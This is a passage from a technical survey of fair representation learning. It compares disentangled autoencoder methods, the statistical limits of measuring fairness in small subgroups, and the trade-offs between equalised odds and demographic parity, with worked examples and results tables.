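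KINDER did better at outlining parts of the eye in medical images, with race, gender and ethnicity as the attributes. Over three runs, the gap in accuracy between subgroups fell from 16.0 points to 7.4, though a simpler method called LEACE reached 8.2. When the task was to predict length of stay in intensive care, the average error in the worst-off subgroup rose from 8.0 to 8.8 days.

### How small subgroups limit measurement

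Creager et al., Sun et al. and Mogharabin et al. each handled at most three sensitive attributes. Methods that train a single fair classifier, without a reusable representation, have handled more. Kearns et al. and Kim et al. each used 18 attributes from the Communities and Crime dataset.

Neither method protects all subgroups equally. Kim and colleagues' method covers groups defined by one or two attributes, plus full combinations that contain more than 1% of the records. With 18 attributes, this gives 36 groups for single attributes, 612 for pairs and only 5 for full combinations. They proved that the error in the measured unfairness depends mainly on the size of the smallest group included and little on the number of groups. In their experiments, large subgroups remained fair on new data, but small ones often did not, even when the training penalty included them.

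Chance alone can produce large gaps between small subgroups. The following table assumes eight subgroups of equal size and a classifier that accepts each person with 50% probability.

| People per subgroup | 95% margin of error for one subgroup's rate | Expected gap between highest and lowest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±22 points | 32 points |
| 100 | ±10 points | 14 points |
| 1,000 | ±3 points | 4.5 points |

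*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much evidence a small subgroup can provide. If a model rejects 30% of the whole population, it must reject at least 6 people in a subgroup of 10 before the difference is statistically significant at the 5% level. If it rejects half of the population, it must reject at least 9 of the 10. If it rejects 90%, the subgroup needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected. At that rate, all 35 would be rejected by chance about 2.5% of the time (0.9³⁵ ≈ 0.025). In a smaller subgroup, even rejecting every member would not be statistically significant evidence that the model puts them at a disadvantage.

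The hospital data contain much smaller subgroups than this. Mogharabin and colleagues report that when they split the 72,114 records by outcome as well as by the three attributes, the largest cell is 24,464 times the size of the smallest. If the smallest cell held two people, the largest would hold 48,928, which is more than all the men (55% of patients) or all the women (45%). The smallest cell must therefore hold one person, an American Indian or Alaska Native woman aged 50 or under who died. The true positive rate for her subgroup is either 0 or 100%, and this rate enters two of the four differences in the gap score. This may explain why the subgroup results changed so much between tests.

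Finding the worst-treated subgroup is also hard when there are many attributes. Kearns and colleagues showed that the search is equivalent to learning to predict the classifier's decisions from the sensitive attributes. Under standard assumptions, no efficient method can solve this problem in every case. Ordinary learning algorithms often work in practice, but they can miss disparities. For example, a linear regression of ŷ on a₁ and a₂ would find no effect in the exclusive-or example unless it included an interaction term.

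One response to noisy estimates is to count only differences that chance is unlikely to explain. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) introduces a score based on the confidence interval of each subgroup's gap. A 15-point gap scores 3 if its interval runs from 3 to 27, and zero if the interval runs from −2 to 32. The paper's training method, SAFER, gives little weight to gaps that could be noise, so that a model does not lose accuracy by correcting differences that do not exist. On sparse datasets, SAFER had a better trade-off between fairness and accuracy than the methods it was compared with.

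However, a small subgroup can score zero even when the model treats it badly. Kearns and colleagues' weighting has a similar effect, and Ferrara and colleagues cite the criticism that it may not adequately protect small subgroups. Collecting more records from these subgroups would address the cause by narrowing the interval. Making the interval 10 times narrower requires about 100 times as many people.

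## What happens when attributes and labels are correlated

Träuble and colleagues found that models trained without labels mix correlated factors. Attribute labels do not solve the problem, because the Flexibly Fair VAE's coordinates cannot match correlated attributes exactly and still be independent of one another.

### Why independent parts cannot hold correlated variables

Suppose a code has a target part z_Y for the label y and a sensitive part b for the attribute a. If z_Y determines y, then y is a function of z_Y. If b determines a, then a is a function of b. Processing a variable cannot add information, so

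I(z_Y; b) ≥ I(y; b) ≥ I(y; a)

If y and a are correlated, the right-hand side is positive, so the two parts must be dependent. For two evenly split variables that agree for 80% of people, the parts share at least the 0.278 bits calculated earlier. In the bank example, two groups of equal size repay at rates of 60% and 30%, so the parts share at least 0.067 bits.

Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, proved the same limit from the other direction: if two attributes are correlated and their latent parts are independent, at least one part must lose information about its attribute. The size of the loss follows from a slightly more general inequality:

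I(y; a) ≤ I(z_Y; b) + H(y | z_Y) + H(a | b)

Suppose we add y to z_Y and a to b. The enlarged parts then share at least I(y; a) bits of information. Adding y increases the shared information by at most H(y | z_Y), the uncertainty about y that remains given z_Y, and adding a increases it by at most H(a | b). If a penalty makes z_Y and b fully independent, these two uncertainties must therefore total at least I(y; a) bits. If b still identifies a exactly, all of that uncertainty is about the label y.

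The loss can also be measured in prediction errors. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) cites a theorem that if a code is independent of a, the error rates in the two groups add up to at least the difference between their base rates (the shares of people with y = 1). This is because any classifier on such a code approves the same share q of both groups. Its error rate in each group is at least the distance between q and that group's base rate, and the two distances add up to at least the difference between the base rates. For the bank, the sum is at least 30 percentage points, so at least one group has an error rate of 15% or more. The parity classifier in the first table makes 21 mistakes per 100 people in each group.

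### Two correlated sensitive attributes

The same inequalities hold for two sensitive attributes a₁ and a₂ and their coordinates b₁ and b₂. In the Flexibly Fair VAE, the penalty weights α and γ determine the trade-off between the coordinates' accuracy and their independence. The penalty for inaccuracy is at least α times H(a₁ | b₁) + H(a₂ | b₂), and the penalty for dependence is at least γ times I(b₁; b₂). The inequality above implies that the two penalties add up to at least I(a₁; a₂) times the smaller of α and γ.

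If γ is no larger than α, the model reaches this minimum by matching both attributes exactly, which leaves their coordinates as dependent as the attributes are. Matching an attribute less exactly to make its coordinate more independent can lower the loss only if γ is larger than α, leaving reconstruction aside. At the ratio that worked best for Creager and colleagues, γ was well below α, so the penalty discourages dependence beyond that between the attributes, but the coordinates keep the attributes' correlation.

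If a user deletes the age coordinate but keeps an accurate disability coordinate, the code still contains at least I(age; disability) bits of information about age, whichever encoder produced it.

### A linear example

Funke and colleagues argued that the parts should be independent only among people with the same attribute value, and they compared this with two other objectives on a problem that has an exact solution. Let y and a be continuous variables with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The record consists of two noisy measurements:

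x₁ = y + noise and x₂ = a + noise

A linear encoder turns x₁ and x₂ into one number for each variable, and the model predicts each variable from its own number. The first objective minimises only the squared prediction error. The second also requires the two numbers to be independent. The third requires them to be independent given y and also independent given a.

The table shows the share of variance that the predictions explain. Funke and colleagues report the values for correlations of 0.8 and 0. The last column, for a reversed correlation, comes from the same formulas.

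| Objective | Prediction of y | Correlation 0.8 (training) | Correlation 0 | Correlation −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision alone | 0.81 x₁ + 0.14 x₂ | 91.9% | 87.6% | 83.3% |
| With independence | 1.07 x₁ − 0.46 x₂ | 69.8% | 65.0% | 60.1% |
| With conditional independence | 0.91 x₁ | 90.9% | 90.9% | 90.9% |

A model trained with supervision alone gives x₂ some weight, because a is evidence about y and helps correct for the noise in x₁. Once a and y are no longer correlated, x₂ only adds error. If a is a sensitive attribute, the model's predictions about people depend partly on their group.

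Requiring independence makes things worse. The model has to subtract 0.46 x₂ to cancel the correlation between the two predictions, although the true values are correlated. This removes information about y that x₁ contained, so the model performs poorly even on the training distribution.

Under conditional independence, the prediction of y ignores x₂. That costs one percentage point in training, and the result no longer depends on the correlation. To see why the conditions lead to this solution, write the two numbers as

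z_Y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and b = v₁x₁ + v₂x₂

Among people with the same y, x₁ varies only because of noise, with a variance of 0.1, while x₂ has a variance of 0.36 + 0.1 = 0.46. The covariance of z_Y and b in this group is 0.1 w₁v₁ + 0.46 w₂v₂. Among people with the same a, it is 0.46 w₁v₁ + 0.1 w₂v₂. Both covariances are zero only if w₁v₁ and w₂v₂ are both zero, so requiring both prevents either measurement from entering both z_Y and b. If only one covariance had to be zero, both measurements could still enter both parts.

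These calculations use a noise variance of 0.1 instead of the paper's printed 0.01, because 0.1 reproduces the printed weights. The sum y + a has a variance of 3.6, and its measurement has noise of variance 0.2, so the best estimate multiplies the measured sum by 3.6 / 3.8 = 0.947. For the difference y − a, the factor is 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.667. Half the sum of these factors is 0.81 and half their difference is 0.14, which match the printed weights. With a noise variance of 0.01, supervision alone would explain 99.0% of the variance. The paper does not give the variance of y and a, however, and 0.01 would be correct if that variance were 0.1, because only the ratio of the two variances matters.

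The last row has a smaller discrepancy. The paper prints a weight of 1 for x₁, which would explain 90.0% of the variance, but the reported 90.9% requires a weight of 1 / 1.1 = 0.91. Both weights meet the conditions, because rescaling a part does not affect its independence.

### Shuffling within an attribute value

For neural networks there is no exact solution, so Funke and colleagues adapted the discriminator method that FactorVAE uses.

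1. The encoder turns a batch of records into codes with one part per attribute. A linear classifier on each part learns to predict that part's attribute.
2. The program picks one attribute and selects the records in the batch that have the same value of it, for example all the women.
3. Within this selection, it leaves the part for the chosen attribute in place and shuffles the other parts across people as one block.
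4. A discriminator, which also receives the attribute value, learns to tell real codes from shuffled ones. The encoder learns to make them indistinguishable.
5. The program repeats this for every value and every attribute.

When the two variables a and y agree for 80% of people, shuffling across the whole batch reduces the agreement to 50%. As long as each part of the representation encodes its variable, the discriminator can detect this change, and the encoder can remove it only by destroying information. Shuffling only among people with a = 1 preserves the agreement, because 80% of them have y = 1 both before and after. The discriminator then detects only dependence that the correlation between a and y does not explain.

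The method needs attributes with discrete values, so age in years would have to be grouped into bands. It takes more computation as the number of attributes and values grows, while an unconditional shuffle takes a constant amount. Small groups are also a problem, because a value that 1% of people have occurs about once in a batch of 100, leaving nothing to shuffle.

The variational autoencoder's KL term also causes a problem, because it pulls all the latent coordinates towards independence, including parts that need to be dependent. Funke and colleagues therefore used ordinary encoders in their experiments.

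The first test used pairs of handwritten digits, each a 3 or an 8, with grey patches covering part of the image. The two digits usually matched in training, while in testing the correlation ranged from never matching to always matching. Supervision alone and unconditional independence both did worse when the correlation changed, while conditional independence gave consistent accuracy. When the patches covered little of the image, supervision alone already worked well, because the model could identify each digit without relying on the other.

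The second test used 10,260 CelebA photographs, chosen so that the labels Male and Smiling had a correlation of 0.8. Most of the men were smiling and most of the women were not. These are the error rates on new images with the same correlation:

| Objective | Women, not smiling (common) | Men, smiling (common) | Women, smiling (rare) | Men, not smiling (rare) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision alone | 4% | 5% | 33% | 49% |
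| With independence | 24% | 28% | 11% | 26% |
| With conditional independence | 9% | 9% | 19% | 25% |

If both labels are evenly split, a correlation of 0.8 means that 90% of the images belong to the two common groups. The overall error rates would then be about 8%, 25% and 10%. Conditional independence raises the overall error rate by about two percentage points and halves the error rate for men who are not smiling. That rate is still almost three times as high as for men who are smiling, so the model still uses the correlation to some extent.

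Conditional independence also separated the parts best. On images without the correlation, DCI Disentanglement was 0.46 for supervision alone, 0.60 with independence and 0.81 with conditional independence. The method kept its advantage when only some images had labels (513 per attribute in the hardest setting), because a shuffle needs the label of only one attribute at a time.

### Equalised odds instead of demographic parity

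Conditional independence corresponds to a different fairness criterion. Suppose z_Y is independent of b among people with the same y, and b determines a. Then z_Y is also independent of a among those people, and so is any prediction ŷ computed from z_Y. This is equalised odds. If the conditions hold only approximately,

I(ŷ; a | y) ≤ I(z_Y; b | y) + H(a | b)

A sensitive part that captures the attribute poorly weakens the guarantee. The second condition, independence given a, keeps b from storing information about the label beyond what a implies, but it is not necessary for equalised odds.

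Zhao and colleagues compare the codes of the two groups directly, without using b. They train one adversary to predict a from the codes of people with y = 0 and another from the codes of people with y = 1, and they train the encoder to make both adversaries fail. They proved that if the groups' codes have the same distribution for each label, every classifier on the codes satisfies equalised odds. On a balanced dataset, their method had a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than earlier fair representations. On an imbalanced one, it was the only method with equal error rates in both groups, but it lost accuracy.

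Xu (2026), in *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, measures how far a finished classifier violates equalised odds with I(ŷ; a | y), which is zero exactly when the criterion holds. When the label and attribute are discrete, this is easy to calculate from the frequencies of their combinations, and Xu adds the estimate to the training loss in place of an adversary. The value is about 0.022 bits for the bank's unconstrained classifier and zero for its equalised-odds classifier. Unlike a penalty on the code, Xu's penalty applies only to the model being trained.

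Neither penalty ensures demographic parity. If both groups have the same true positive rate (TPR) and the same false positive rate (FPR), the law of total probability gives

Δ_DP = |base rate in group 0 − base rate in group 1| × |TPR − FPR|

For the bank's equalised-odds classifier, this is 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24. In *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) conclude from this relation that both criteria can hold only if the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR, in which case the classifier is no better than chance.

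One illustration of the choice is a bank that preselects mortgage applications. The applicants are 6,000 experienced workers, a third of whom would repay on time, and 2,000 young workers, a tenth of whom would repay on time.

| Preselection | Repayers selected, both groups | Non-repayers selected, experienced and young | All applicants selected, experienced and young |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both criteria | 30% | 30% and 30% | 30% and 30% |
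| Equalised odds only | 70% | 30% and 30% | 43% and 34% |
| Demographic parity only | 70% | 10% and 26% | 30% and 30% |

The first option amounts to selecting applicants at random. The third selects equal shares of the two groups by accepting many more young workers who would not repay.

Under equalised odds, the parity gap Δ_DP cannot exceed the gap between the base rates, because TPR and FPR differ by at most 1. Zhao and colleagues also proved this bound. The theorem about error rates no longer implies any mistakes, because a perfect classifier satisfies equalised odds.

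Someone who also wants a smaller parity gap can add a separate limit. For compressed representations, *An Information Geometric Approach to Fairness With Equalized Odds Constraint* (2025) requires zero mutual information between the code and the attribute given the task, and also limits how strongly the code and the attribute may be correlated. The paper assumes that the attribute affects the data only through the task. Under this assumption, any code computed from the data automatically satisfies equalised odds, so of these two requirements, only the limit on correlation restricts the code.

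The main disadvantage for reusable representations is that the guarantee applies to only one label. Training an encoder for equalised odds on loan repayment does not guarantee equalised odds on job performance, whereas a code that is independent of a gives demographic parity for every label. The encoder also needs the label y during training, which the Flexibly Fair VAE's encoder does not.

Conditional independence has a similar meaning for two sensitive attributes. If b₂ is independent of b₁ given a₂, and b₁ determines a₁, then the predictions of a classifier that uses only b₂ do not depend on a₁ among people with the same a₂. In the earlier example, predictions from the disability coordinate would not depend on age among people with the same disability status, but they could still differ between age groups overall.

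### Correlations hidden inside an attribute value

Conditioning on an attribute value treats everyone with that value as one group. *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (Hu and Chen, 2026) studies data in which such a group contains several clusters, or modes. For example, when activities are recognised from motion sensors, "walking" includes strolling and brisk walking, and some users hardly ever walk briskly. The mode is then correlated with the user's identity even among recordings that all have the label "walking", which Hu and Chen call a hidden correlation.

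Let m be the mode within an attribute a₁, and let z₁ and z₂ be the latent parts for a₁ and a second attribute a₂. Their proposition states that if

I(m; a₂ | a₁) > 0

then making z₁ and z₂ independent given a₁ forces z₁ to lose information about the mode or z₂ to lose information about a₂. The short proof from the start of this section works here too, with everything conditioned on a₁. If z₁ determined m and z₂ determined a₂, the parts would share at least I(m; a₂ | a₁) bits. Losing the mode can hurt the prediction of a₁ itself. Brisk walking resembles running, so a model that cannot represent it separately may confuse the two.

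To handle correlated attributes and labels, the CoDID method shuffles z₂ within modes. Datasets rarely label the modes, so CoDID must find them. It first trains an encoder, then clusters the codes z₁ within each value of a₁, using an algorithm that also estimates the number of clusters. It then shuffles z₂ within each cluster, trains the encoder further and repeats the clustering at intervals.

Clustering mistakes can reinforce themselves. If a cluster mixes two modes that are correlated with a₂, the same proposition applies inside the cluster, so the encoder loses information about the modes and the next clustering is worse. Splitting one mode into two clusters does less harm, because later training tends to merge the two halves again.

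CoDID deals with mixed clusters by giving the shuffled codes different weights. Suppose a cluster contains two modes in equal numbers, and a₂ = 1 for 75% of the first and 25% of the second. The four combinations of mode and a₂ make up 37.5%, 12.5%, 12.5% and 37.5% of the real codes, but 25% each after shuffling. Weights of 1.5 for the two common combinations and 0.5 for the rare ones remove the mismatch. A small network learns the weights by testing whether the encoder can still predict a₁ and reconstruct the record after a training step. Codes from different modes get different weights, and CoDID uses these differences to split the cluster.

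Hu and Chen compared CoDID with 14 other methods on seven datasets. In the three image datasets, they created the correlations themselves and reversed them for the test. The other four contain sensor recordings, and the test used people or machine conditions absent from the training data. The table gives the percentage accuracy in predicting a₁. The column "Conditioned on attribute" shows results for the method of Funke and colleagues.

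| Dataset | Supervision alone | Conditioned on attribute | Best competing method | CoDID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 79.2 | 58.5 | 81.7 | 85.2 |
| Coloured clothing | 77.8 | 61.8 | 79.3 | 84.1 |
| Dogs and backgrounds | 55.6 | 53.0 | 56.0 | 68.3 |
| UCI-HAR (activities) | 71.2 | 71.4 | 74.9 | 86.2 |
| RealWorld (activities) | 64.6 | 65.4 | 66.0 | 70.9 |
| HHAR (activities) | 80.8 | 80.2 | 82.5 | 88.4 |
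| MFD (machine faults) | 72.7 | 78.8 | 78.8 | 90.7 |

On average, CoDID was 7.8 percentage points more accurate than the best competing method. Conditioning on the attribute did much worse than supervision alone on the coloured digits and clothing, where the hidden correlations were strong by design. On the sensor data it did about as well as supervision alone or better, so how much conditioning hurts depends on how strong these correlations are.

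A hidden correlation can also damage the part for a different attribute. In an artificial dataset with four attributes, one attribute had no modes of its own, and supervision alone predicted it with 99% accuracy after the correlations were reversed. But it was correlated with another attribute's modes, and conditioning on attribute values reduced the accuracy to 48%. CoDID reached more than 99%.

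The modes can be hard to find. The clustering was 82% accurate on the digits but only 26% on the 20 dog breeds. When the clothing images were very noisy, CoDID performed worse than a version given the true modes. CoDID also had the most parameters of the methods compared and one of the two longest training times.

None of the seven datasets is a fairness benchmark. Conditioning on modes also does not guarantee equalised odds. Suppose people default on loans because they lose their job or because they fall ill, and a classifier approves 5% of defaulters who lost their job and 25% of those who fell ill, whatever their group. If 90% of the defaulters in group 0 lost their job and 90% of those in group 1 fell ill, the classifier approves 7% of defaulters in group 0 and 23% in group 1. This gap can occur even when the code is independent of the group within each mode. A lender that needs equalised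 odds has to condition on y alone and accept that the code will lose some information about why people default.

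## Adding a separate latent part for the target label

The Flexibly Fair VAE learns its code without the target label, so information about the label can end up in the sensitive part and be lost when that part is deleted. *README*, a 2020 preprint by Sungho Park and colleagues, reports an example on CelebA, with attractiveness as the label and sex as the sensitive attribute. A classifier predicted attractiveness with 67.4% accuracy from the sensitive part and 62.7% from the rest of the code.

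The sensitive part was unusually large in this test. The preprint gave sex 30 of the code's 60 coordinates, whereas Creager and colleagues used one coordinate per attribute. Thirty coordinates can hold much more than a person's sex, so removing them probably removed more information about the label than removing a single coordinate would have. Removing a single coordinate would still lose some of that information, because anything that predicts sex also helps to predict a label correlated with sex.

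### How FD-VAE divides the code

The preprint's own model, FD-VAE, has a target part z_Y for the label, a sensitive part b, and a shared part z_R for information that predicts both. Each has 20 coordinates. Training combines four terms:

1. The first is the usual VAE objective.
2. A penalty with weight 50 reduces the total correlation between the three parts. A discriminator estimates it, as in the Flexibly Fair VAE.
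3. A classification loss with weight 5 trains one classifier to predict y from z_Y and another to predict a from b.
4. An adversarial loss with weight 10 does the reverse. Two more classifiers try to predict a from z_Y and y from b, and the encoder learns to make them fail.

The shared part, z_R, has no loss of its own. Information that predicts both y and a raises the fourth term whether it is in z_Y or in b, but the decoder needs it to rebuild the picture, so storing it in z_R adds least to the loss. Details that predict neither, such as the background, can go in any part. *CAD-VAE*, which builds on FD-VAE and a 2024 model called FADES, trains the shared part directly.

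The third part makes it easier to keep the parts independent when the labels are correlated. Suppose long hair makes a face more likely to be labelled "female" and more likely to be labelled "attractive". If z_R holds hair length, and z_Y and b hold the other clues to their respective labels, the three parts can be independent even though the labels are correlated. However, z_Y alone then predicts y less well than the whole code does.

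To predict y, the user freezes the encoder and discards b. The shared part z_R still contains information about sex, so a single layer f maps it to 20 numbers, and the classifier takes z_Y + f(z_R) as input. The user trains f against an adversary that predicts sex from f(z_R), so this step needs the sensitive labels again. Because the adversary's input is f(z_R) alone, it cannot detect information about sex that appears only when z_Y and f(z_R) are combined.

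The preprint measured what each part contains by training classifiers on it. The table shows their accuracy:

| Model and latent part | Attractiveness | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| Flexibly Fair VAE, non-sensitive part | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| Flexibly Fair VAE, sensitive part | 67.4% | 76.7% |
| FD-VAE, target part | 60.3% | 63.0% |
| FD-VAE, sensitive part | 56.6% | 67.3% |
| FD-VAE, shared part | 67.2% | 68.9% |

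The shared part predicts attractiveness better than the target part does, and sex better than the sensitive part does, so the parts are less cleanly separated than their names suggest. The target part does leak less about sex than the Flexibly Fair VAE's non-sensitive part. Its 63.0% accuracy in predicting sex is not far above chance, since always guessing "woman" would be right for a little under 60% of CelebA.

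Fixing every part at 20 coordinates is a guess about how much information each needs. The learned mask of Shkabrii and colleagues avoids this guess by computing for each coordinate

V_group / (V_label + V_group)

where V_label is the coordinate's variance among people with the same label and V_group its variance among people in the same sensitive group. If the result is above 0.5, the coordinate follows the label more closely than the group, and the classifier may use it. A coordinate with V_label = 0.4 and V_group = 0.8 scores 0.67 and stays. There is no shared part, so a coordinate that follows both goes wherever the link is stronger, and the HSIC penalty has to remove the sensitive information from those that stay.

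### Small gaps and weak classifiers

Park and colleagues measured fairness mainly by the equal-opportunity gap, the difference between the groups' true positive rates. These are the preprint's results with sex as the sensitive attribute. Balanced accuracy is the share of correct predictions in each of the four combinations of sex and true label, averaged over the four.

| Label | Model | True positive rate, men | True positive rate, women | Gap (points) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
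|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive | Plain VAE | 54.3% | 81.5% | 27.2 | 70.6% | 65.3% |
| Attractive | Flexibly Fair VAE | 54.9% | 73.4% | 17.7 | 62.7% | 59.5% |
| Attractive | FD-VAE | 66.2% | 67.6% | 1.3 | 64.1% | 63.5% |
| Wavy hair | Plain VAE | 5.5% | 52.7% | 47.1 | 73.0% | 59.0% |
| Wavy hair | Flexibly Fair VAE | 4.5% | 25.7% | 21.1 | 67.7% | 54.3% |
| Wavy hair | FD-VAE | 3.8% | 17.2% | 13.4 | 66.1% | 52.9% |

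For attractiveness, the reported equal opportunity gap fell from 17.7 points with the Flexibly Fair VAE to 1.3 with FD-VAE, and accuracy rose slightly. The Flexibly Fair VAE's two rates actually differ by 18.5 points. However, equal opportunity covers only people whose true label is "attractive". Among the others, FD-VAE wrongly predicted "attractive" for 36% of men and 44% of women.

The result for wavy hair is much weaker. FD-VAE recognised it in 3.8% of the men and 17.2% of the women who had it. A classifier that predicts "no" for everybody has no gap between men and women and a balanced accuracy of 50%. FD-VAE reached only 52.9%, so much of the improvement came from predicting "yes" less often. Women with wavy hair were still 4.5 times as likely as men to have it recognised, compared with 5.7 times for the Flexibly Fair VAE. *FairNVT* reports a similar balanced measure because plain accuracy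 can be misleading when one label is much more common than the other.

The same problem appears on UTKFace, a collection of about 23,700 face photographs. Age and sex were correlated in the preprint's training set, with one sex four times as common as the other among people under 35 and the reverse ratio among older people. The test set was balanced. When the label was whether a person was under 35, FD-VAE had a gap of 2.0 points, against 13.6 for the Flexibly Fair VAE, but its accuracy was 54.1%, where random guessing would get 50%. The plain VAE reached 60.7%.

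*Learning Disentangled Representation for Fair Facial Attribute Classification via Fairness-aware Information Alignment* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) reports revised results, with wavy hair dropped from the main comparison and stronger competing methods added. The following figures are for attractiveness and sex. The equalised-odds gap is the average of the differences in true positive and true negative rates.

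| Model | Equal-opportunity gap | Equalised-odds gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexibly Fair VAE | 15.0 | 16.6 | 62.2% |
| Flexibly Fair VAE with a label classifier | 15.6 | 17.2 | 66.3% |
| Adversarial training, undivided code | 7.6 | 10.7 | 64.5% |
| Target and sensitive parts only | 3.4 | 5.7 | 64.1% |
| Three parts, prediction from z_Y | 1.8 | 2.1 | 60.3% |
| Three parts, z_R used as it is | 19.8 | 20.8 | 67.1% |
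| Three parts, z_R cleaned (full FD-VAE) | 1.3 | 4.9 | 64.1% |

Training the Flexibly Fair VAE's non-sensitive part to predict the label made it more accurate but no fairer, consistent with Louizos and colleagues' warning about correlated labels. The large improvement came in the fourth row, where the label has its own part and the adversaries are active. That version is as accurate as the full model. Adding the shared part and its cleaning step reduced the equalised-odds gap by only another 0.8 points, so the evidence that the shared part helps is fairly weak. Park and colleagues state that they chose the fairest result for every model, and they give no spread between training runs, so differences of a point or two could be due to chance.

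### Perpendicular parts are not independent parts

Adversaries and discriminators can make training unstable, and several groups have looked for a simpler way to separate the parts. In *Fairness by Learning Orthogonal Disentangled Representations*, Sarhan, Navab and colleagues (2020) gave the two parts different priors. When each part has two coordinates, the target part has a normal prior centred on (1, 0) and the sensitive part has one centred on (0, 1). These centres are orthogonal, and the usual KL penalty pulls each part towards its own prior.

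This does not make the parts independent. Draw one random vector u for each person, with standard normal coordinates, and set

z_Y = (1, 0) + u and b = (0, 1) + u

Over the whole population, both parts match their priors exactly, yet anyone who knows z_Y can compute b. Orthogonality describes only where the two sets of codes are centred, so it doesn't guarantee independence, which depends on how the codes vary together from person to person. Shifting every target code by (−1, 0) would restore the standard prior without changing the information in the codes.

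Two codes can be perpendicular for every person and still determine each other, as (1 + e, 0) and (0, 1 + e) do for every value of e. *FairNVT*, which penalises the squared cosine between a person's task code and sensitive code, therefore adds an HSIC penalty between the task code and the sensitive attribute. It also keeps the sensitive code in the classifier's input, after limiting its length to C and adding noise with standard deviation σC to each coordinate. If two groups' codes were 2C apart before the noise, the furthest the limit allows, a classifier could still tell the groups apart with 84% accuracy at σ = 1 and 54% at σ = 10, so the noise has to be strong to hide the group.

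Sarhan and colleagues added a second mechanism, entropy maximisation. A discriminator predicts the sensitive attribute from z_Y, and the encoder learns to make the discriminator's prediction as close as possible to an even split. This is safer than rewarding the encoder for the discriminator's mistakes. A discriminator that gives everyone's true sex a probability of 10% is always wrong, but reversing its answers would reveal everyone's sex.

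A weakness of the published algorithm is that it trains the discriminator itself to give even splits for z_Y, as well as to predict the attribute from b. Because b and z_Y have different centres, the discriminator could learn to recognise z_Y by its position and output 50% there, even if z_Y still contained the attribute.

The audits used newly trained classifiers, so this weakness does not affect them. On Adult, a classifier recovered sex from z_Y with 68.3% accuracy, compared with 67% for always guessing the larger group. In tests that removed components one at a time, neither orthogonal priors nor entropy maximisation alone helped noticeably on most datasets. The exception was CIFAR-10, where orthogonal priors worked better without the entropy term. Training a second part to predict the attribute, with no constraint between the parts, was enough to reduce leakage on three of the five datasets.

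CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small pictures, show how much a label can reveal by itself. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, such as horses and trucks. The label was whether the picture showed something living, and the sensitive attribute was the class. Someone who knows only the label can guess one class for living things and another for everything else, and be right 20% of the time. At the model's label accuracy of 97.3%, this falls to about 19.5%, and the audit of z_Y reached 19.1%. CIFAR-100 has 20 broad categories of five classes each. At the model's label accuracy of 70.7%, guessing a class within the predicted category would be right about 14.1% of the time, and the audit reached 14.5%. The codes therefore revealed hardly anything about the class beyond the label, and no code that predicts the label this well could reveal much less.

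A later comparison on the photographs of faces under different lighting is less favourable to the orthogonal model. *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (2025) lists 52% accuracy in recovering the light's direction from that model's codes. The accuracy for its own method, a modified form of entropy maximisation, was 20%, no better than guessing.

### A classifier on each side of the division

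*Guided Variational Autoencoder for Disentanglement Learning* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2020) gives each labelled attribute one coordinate and two classifiers. The first classifier predicts the attribute from its own coordinate, and the encoder learns to make this easy ("excitation"). The second predicts the same attribute from all the other coordinates, and the encoder learns to make this impossible ("inhibition"). Because the second classifier predicts the attribute itself, it can detect leakage that the total correlation penalty misses when b_j captures a_j only roughly.

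With several attributes, the pairs can also detect the exclusive-or pattern, because the inhibition classifier for a₁ also receives the coordinate for a₂. If the remaining coordinates encode whether the two attributes differ, the classifier can combine them with the a₂ coordinate to predict a₁.

Ding and colleagues trained one model on CelebA with a coordinate for gender, another for smiling and 14 for everything else. In each test, they varied one of the two labelled coordinates and generated 10,000 faces. Using a separate classifier, they confirmed that values below −1 switched the attribute on and values above 1 switched it off. Without inhibition, changing the gender coordinate also changed smiles and sunglasses. The researchers wanted to control generated pictures and measured neither a fairness gap nor leakage, although one could treat smiling as the target label and gender as the sensitive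 attribute.

*FairDRL-ST* (Zhao, Shao and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar pairing to forecast demand for taxis and shared bicycles in New York. Each record describes a cell of a city map, and the sensitive attribute is a property of the cell's residents, such as race. One network reproduces the attribute from the sensitive part. Another tries to predict it from the non-sensitive part, while the encoder is trained to make that prediction fail. A total correlation penalty separates the two parts further. The model has no target part, presumably because it already reconstructs past demand, which is close to what it forecasts. The paper calls the method unsupervised, but both networks need the true attribute during training.

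On the taxi data, the researchers compared predicted demand per resident in areas with an advantaged majority and in other areas. The gap was 34.6 with only the first network, 32.5 with only the second and 24.5 with both, so giving the sensitive information a separate place in the representation helped. The best earlier method of the same kind had a gap of 38.5 and almost the same forecasting error. A method that penalised a fairness gap directly reduced the gap to 10.6, but its error was 8% higher. The gap in actual demand was 114.8, so by this measure a perfect forecast would have been much less fair than any of these. Whether a smaller gap is an improvement depends on why recorded demand is low in some areas. If people there take few taxis because few are available, a forecast that reproduces past demand will keep taxis scarce there.

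### Comparing people with the same label

*Learning Fair Representation via Distributional Contrastive Disentanglement* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2022) introduces FarconVAE, which separates the latent parts without an adversary by comparing pairs of records. The records in each pair have the same label but different values of the sensitive attribute. The second can be the record of a similar person from the dataset or a copy of the first with the attribute changed.

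Training pulls the two non-sensitive codes together by reducing the KL divergence between them. It pushes the two sensitive codes apart, and each person's sensitive code away from their non-sensitive code. The penalty for being too close is either exp(−KL) or 1 / (1 + KL). If two codes have a standard deviation of 1 and means three units apart, the KL divergence is 4.5, and the penalties are 0.01 and 0.18. The second version keeps pushing codes apart when they are already well separated, which Oh and colleagues expect to cause overfitting on small or noisy datasets.

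Like orthogonal priors, pushing a person's two codes apart doesn't guarantee that they are independent. A copy of z shifted by three units is far from z but completely dependent on it. Pulling non-sensitive codes together does more for fairness. If this succeeds for every pair, z has the same distribution in both groups among people with the same label, which gives equalised odds.

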